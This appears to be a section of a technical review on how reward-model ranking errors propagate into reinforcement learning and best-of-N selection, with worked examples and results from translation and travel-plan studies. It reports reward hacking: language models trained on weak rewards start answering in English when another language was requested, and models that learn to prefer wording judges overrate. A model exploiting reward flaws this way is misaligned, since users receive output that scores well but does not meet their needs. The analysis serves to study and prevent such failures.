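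If the scorer could fit every pair, rescaling would not change the population minimiser under the logistic link, because the weights on the pairs would make no difference. Rescaling matters when training is short or the scorer is limited. Similarly, Hollender and Kraiczy's condition for respecting unanimous preferences requires all feature differences to have the same length. However, pairs with similar representations may also be pairs that annotators find hard, and stronger updates on them would then give more influence to the least reliable labels.

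### What one reversal costs in reinforcement learning

Reversals cause harm when someone uses the scores. In group-based reinforcement learning, each answer's score becomes an advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers the answer's probability. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *GRRM*, give the standard formula for an answer with score $s_i$:

$$A_i = \frac{s_i - \text{mean}(s)}{\text{std}(s)}$$

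Suppose a language model writes four answers, A to D, with true scores of 4.0, 2.2, 2.0 and 0. The table shows their advantages if the reward model scores them correctly, if it swaps the scores of the close pair B and C, and if it swaps those of the distant pair A and D.

| Answer | True score | Correct | B and C swapped | A and D swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 1.38 | 1.38 | −1.45 |
| B | 2.2 | 0.11 | −0.04 | 0.11 |
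| C | 2.0 | −0.04 | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| D | 0 | −1.45 | −1.45 | 1.38 |

If training changes the log-probability of each answer in proportion to its advantage, the average true score initially changes in proportion to $\sum_i A_i r_i$. This sum is 5.67 with correct scores, 5.64 with the close pair swapped and −5.62 with the distant pair swapped. Swapping B and C gives both of them the wrong sign, yet it costs only 0.5% of the improvement. Swapping A and D turns the improvement into a loss of almost the same size. In general, exchanging the scores of two answers with a gap of $d$ lowers the sum by

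$$\frac{d^2}{\text{std}(s)}$$

so a gap twice as wide costs four times as much.

Yang and colleagues write that any ranking inversion produces adversarial gradients. This is true for the two answers whose order is inverted, but as the example shows, the update as a whole can still be almost as good as it would be without the inversion.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the scores, so the Bradley-Terry model's large margins in the ordinal-feedback comparison would do no extra harm here. But the division also enlarges small differences. If the four true scores were 40 times closer together, the advantages would be exactly the same, and training would push just as hard to separate nearly equal answers. Reversing the top and bottom answers would then lose little true score directly, but it would still produce a full-sized update in the wrong direction.

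### Similar test accuracy, very different training

Yang and colleagues built GRRM, a reward model for machine translation that processes all the candidate translations of a sentence together, writes a comparison and then scores them. They compared it with a Bradley-Terry model and a model that writes a separate assessment of each translation. They trained all three, starting from the language model Qwen2.5-7B, on Chinese-English translations that Gemini 2.5 Pro had judged.

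The separate assessments often gave several translations the same top score. When all the scores in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the language model learns nothing from the group. Li and colleagues saw an extreme case in a small trial, where a model that scored image captions one at a time gave all 160 a 4.0 on every criterion.

The table compares average ranking accuracy on external tests with translation quality after reinforcement learning, as scored by another language model. The two Chinese-English columns use difficult texts with idioms and slang.

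| Reward model | Ranking accuracy | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | English to seven other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | – | 80.8 | 74.3 | 65.7 |
| Separate assessments | 48.6% | 84.3 | 46.4 | 8.2 |
| Bradley-Terry | 62.1% | 85.6 | 66.9 | 64.9 |
| GRRM | 64.4% | 87.3 | 84.4 | 83.9 |

The Bradley-Terry model's ranking accuracy was within 2.3 percentage points of GRRM's, and within 0.3 points on English-to-Russian translations. But when the two models were used as rewards, the resulting scores differed by 19 points on translation from English into the seven other languages.

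The difference arose because the language models trained on the two weaker rewards began to answer in English when the task called for another language. An English sentence is far worse than a German translation for a user who needs German, so these reversals are of the most harmful kind. The ranking tests used translations from real translation systems, which rarely make this mistake, so the tests were unlikely to reveal the problem. During reinforcement learning, the models produced more of whatever scored well, until answers in English became common.

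GRRM's advantage may come both from reading the translations together and from reasoning in writing before it scores, which the Bradley-Terry model does not do. The model that assesses each translation separately also reasons, but it was trained on a different set of Gemini judgements, each made on a single translation. On the difficult texts, GRRM scored an expert's translation above a machine's 74% of the time, compared with 59% for the Bradley-Terry model. The Bradley-Terry model was ahead on two of the five ordinary test sets, by 0.6 and 4.4 percentage points.

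HUMOR's reinforcement learning stage had a smaller effect. Human raters' average humour score rose from 2.68 to 2.83 on a five-point scale, while their originality score fell from 2.90 to 2.79. Each rater judged only three to five memes per method, so neither change is strong evidence about the reward model.

### When noise gives an answer the wrong sign

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, calculate how often random errors in the scores turn an advantage from positive to negative or the reverse. Suppose every score in a group of $G$ answers has an independent, normally distributed error with variance $v$. The error in an answer's distance from the group average then has variance $v(1-1/G)$, because the answer's own error is part of the average. For an answer whose true score is one standard deviation from the average, the chance of the correct sign is

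$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\text{SNR}}}{\sqrt{1-1/G}}\right)$$

where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the variance of the true scores within the group divided by $v$.

When a group has eight answers and the reward model's errors have the same standard deviation as the true rewards, an answer one standard deviation from the group average gets an advantage with the wrong sign 14% of the time. The rate is 46% for an answer a tenth of a standard deviation from the average, and under 2% for an answer two standard deviations away. Independent errors therefore mostly give the wrong sign to answers whose advantages should be small.

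Zheng and colleagues studied language models that judged travel plans for several people with conflicting wishes. They rewrote each of 60 plans in 55 ways that kept its content, then measured how much the scores varied. For plans of medium and high quality, the variance rose from 0.59 with two travellers to 1.10 with eight. They attribute part of this to the models weighing the travellers differently from one version to the next, which changes the score most when some travellers are much happier with the plan than others.

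These errors fit the formula's assumption of independence poorly. One of the three judges, Gemini 3 Flash, gave identical scores whenever it was given identical text, so all of its variation came from the wording. If a judge consistently gives higher scores to a certain way of presenting a plan, the errors won't cancel out over many groups. Reinforcement learning can train a model to use the higher-scoring wording every time, as it did with English answers to translation tasks.

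### Choosing the best of several answers

When a developer uses a reward model to choose the best of $N$ samples, only the top of the ranking matters. Sriraman and Block's guarantee for reward models that misorder few pairs, described earlier, holds only if $N$ is well chosen, because the same share of reversed pairs can have very different effects.

Two hypothetical reward models each reverse about 2% of pairs. The first divides all answers into 50 equal bands of quality and ranks the bands correctly, but orders the answers within each band backwards. The second ranks everything correctly except the worst 1% of answers, which it scores highest. The table shows how often the chosen answer is truly better than a random answer from the same language model.

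| Samples | Perfect ranking | Close pairs reversed | Worst 1% ranked at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 80% | 77% |
| 16 | 94% | 94% | 80% |
| 64 | 98% | 98% | 52% |
| 256 | 99.6% | 98% | 8% |

The first model is nearly as useful as a perfect one at every sample size. With the second model, the success rate peaks at about 82% at around ten samples and then falls sharply. Each sample has a 1% chance of being one of the overrated answers, so 256 samples include at least one of them 92% of the time, and the model always picks one whenever they are present.

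Both models would be 98% accurate on a benchmark of randomly chosen pairs. People could tell them apart by sampling a few hundred answers to each prompt and reading the ones each model scores highest.
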